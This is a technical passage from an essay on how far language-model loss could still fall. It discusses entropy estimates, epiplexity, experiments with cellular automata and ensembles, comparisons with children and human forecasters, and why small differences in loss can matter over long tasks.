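The entropy per character of text may approach zero as the text gets longer. Hilberg's hypothesis is that the entropy of a passage grows as a power of its length. If the entropy of n characters were proportional to n^0.8, for example, the average per character would fall by 37% with every tenfold increase in length and approach zero. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives neural scaling laws from this kind of growth. But estimates of the entropy of language converge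 extremely slowly, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes, so the observed trend may not continue in longer texts.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses a related quantity, the rate at which the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer, to explain how fast networks learn from data. This suggests that slow learning is partly due to the statistics of text, and not only to poor training methods. The result does not set a minimum for other learners, because the paper estimates predictability from the losses of trained networks, which are only upper bounds on the entropy. A pattern that no existing network can find, such as the key to a cipher stream, would look like randomness and be counted in the constant term.

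### Information for an observer with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a measure of information that takes account of such limits. They consider every program that can compute the probabilities of the data, and generate samples with those probabilities, within T steps. They then choose the one with the shortest two-part code, whose length is the program's own length plus its expected log loss on the data.

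The log loss of this best program is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to an observer with T steps. The program's length is the "epiplexity", the structure that such an observer can learn. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, and an endlessly repeated pattern has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator is like coin flips in both respects for any observer limited to polynomial time.

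Their experiments with cellular automata show that sources with similar K can differ greatly in how hard they are to predict. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off, and a rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Every such rule fits in eight bits. The researchers trained transformers to predict the row after 48 updates. With rule 15, the networks soon predicted almost perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress, and with rule 54 they kept improving slowly as they trained. The three programs are almost equally short, so the differences come from the computation needed to use them.

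In another test with Rule 30, the researchers hid h bits of the starting row, so the network had to infer them from the output as it appeared. The loss eventually fell to h bits, the best possible, but the computation needed to get there grew exponentially with h.

A feasible predictor may also need a longer program than the one that generated its data. On rule 54, networks that predicted the final row directly gradually learned more about the shapes that move across the row and what happens when they collide. Networks that wrote out the intermediate rows did worse at first. Above a certain amount of computation, they abruptly did better, apparently because they had learned to apply the rule step by step, and the description length dropped. With less computation, the best feasible solution was a long list of shortcuts. Finzi and colleagues consider such sudden simplifications uncommon and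 expect more computation to reveal more structure in natural data.

This weakens the headroom argument, because K is the wrong benchmark for a practical learner. Some of the bits the learner needs beyond K go toward shortcuts that make prediction computationally feasible. The right comparison is with the best program that runs in the available time, and for text nobody knows how long that program is or how well it predicts.

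The new measure does not give this number either, because researchers have to estimate it by training networks. One estimate uses the area between the loss curve and the final loss. For the Chinchilla formula, this is β times the earlier sum, or about 88 billion bits. A more rigorous method, which encodes the training of one network by another, typically gives results several times smaller. When Finzi and colleagues applied it to a dataset of small photographs, over 99% of the information counted as random. But the networks had at most 160 million weights, and a better program might predict some of what they could not.

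### What more computation gets from the same data

More computation on the same data improves prediction a good deal, so present systems are not yet extracting nearly everything from their data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained language models on a fixed set of 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation. They made the networks larger, went through the data many times, penalised large weights much more heavily than usual and averaged the predictions of several networks. They estimated that, in that limit, these methods would match their baseline with about a fifth of the data.

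A large saving in data can reduce loss only slightly. If the same fivefold gain held at Chinchilla's scale, the data term in the formula would fall by about 45%, or 0.05 bits per token, which is less than 2% of the total loss. People could therefore disagree about whether the same result is large, depending on whether they measure headroom in data or in bits.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied averaging in more detail. An ensemble is a set of networks that predict together. Its average prediction has a lower loss than the average loss of its members, and the difference measures how much they disagree. Averaging cannot remove the error that the members share, which is the ensemble's remaining loss above the entropy.

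The networks' disagreement and their shared error both shrink as models grow, but disagreement shrinks more slowly. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by about 31% and shared error by about 42%, according to the fitted exponents. Averaging therefore recovers a growing share of the reducible loss in larger models. For a fixed dataset and a fixed total number of weights, the researchers expect several networks to become competitive with one large network at large scales. The exact shares depend on the uncertain constant, but the disagreement does not, so this room for improvement exists whatever the constant's value. Networks that share most of their training gain less from averaging because they disagree much less.

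These methods still search for good weights within one kind of network. Zenil and colleagues expect larger gains from systems that write explicit programs or equations and test them. They think recent systems such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra partly do this. A system that can run a short program on its data avoids the limits of a single pass through a transformer, but it still has to find the program.

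### Comparisons with people

Children are the best-known evidence that learning can require less data. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on that amount of text. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 150,000 times as many.

Part of a child's advantage could be knowledge inherited through evolution. In the discussion of *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, one commenter pointed out that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, which limits how much it can specify in advance. Others replied that a genome needs a living cell to interpret it, which also contains information. The author was partly persuaded and agreed that much smaller learning systems might be possible. Children also see, touch and ask questions, so a word count understates how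 much data they receive.

The comparison is good evidence that a learner can acquire a language from far less text, but weaker evidence about predicting the web, because a child does not learn most of what a language model knows. People are also poor at next-token prediction, the task that language models train on. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues measured how often people's first guesses were right and, in a second experiment, how much probability they gave to the correct token. People did worse on both than even relatively small models of the time, such as GPT-3 Ada. Human performance therefore does not show how much better a model could become at this task.

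Forecasting real events is a fairer test for people, and a model cannot have memorised the answers. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records, still beat every language model on its ForecastBench test. It extrapolated that models would catch up around the end of 2026. The best model in that comparison was GPT-4.5, which is now several generations old, so the ranking may already have changed.

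When people outperform a model, they prove that better forecasts are possible. If the model caught up, we would lose this proof, but there could still be room for improvement, because nobody knows how predictable elections or wars are. The entropy of such events is as uncertain as that of text.

### When a small difference in loss matters

Even if only a few percent of the loss is reducible, removing it could change what a system can do, because a skill may affect so few tokens that learning it barely lowers the average loss. For example, learning to work out the two-digit answer at the end of a page of mathematics may improve the prediction of only the tokens in that answer.

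Small differences in loss also compound over long tasks. If one system gives the right step a probability of 99% and another gives it 99.9%, their losses differ by 0.013 bits per step. Over 500 steps, if each system samples its steps independently and any error is fatal, the first succeeds 0.7% of the time and the second 61%. A system that can check its work would narrow this gap, but the average loss does not measure that ability.

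The remaining improvements may well lie in such places. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that as models grow, their predictions come to agree on easy tokens first, so difficult tokens account for an increasing share of the remaining disagreement. But a difficult token may be something unimportant, such as a minor character's name or the digits of a hash, and predicting it better would not make a system more capable.

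When two networks are trained on different data, the one with the higher loss can even do better on new tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. The networks given the position first had a higher loss because the games were harder to predict in that order. After further training on new tasks, those networks solved chess puzzles as well as the others and were better at judging who was ahead. They had probably learned more about how positions arise, because they had to predict the moves from the final position.
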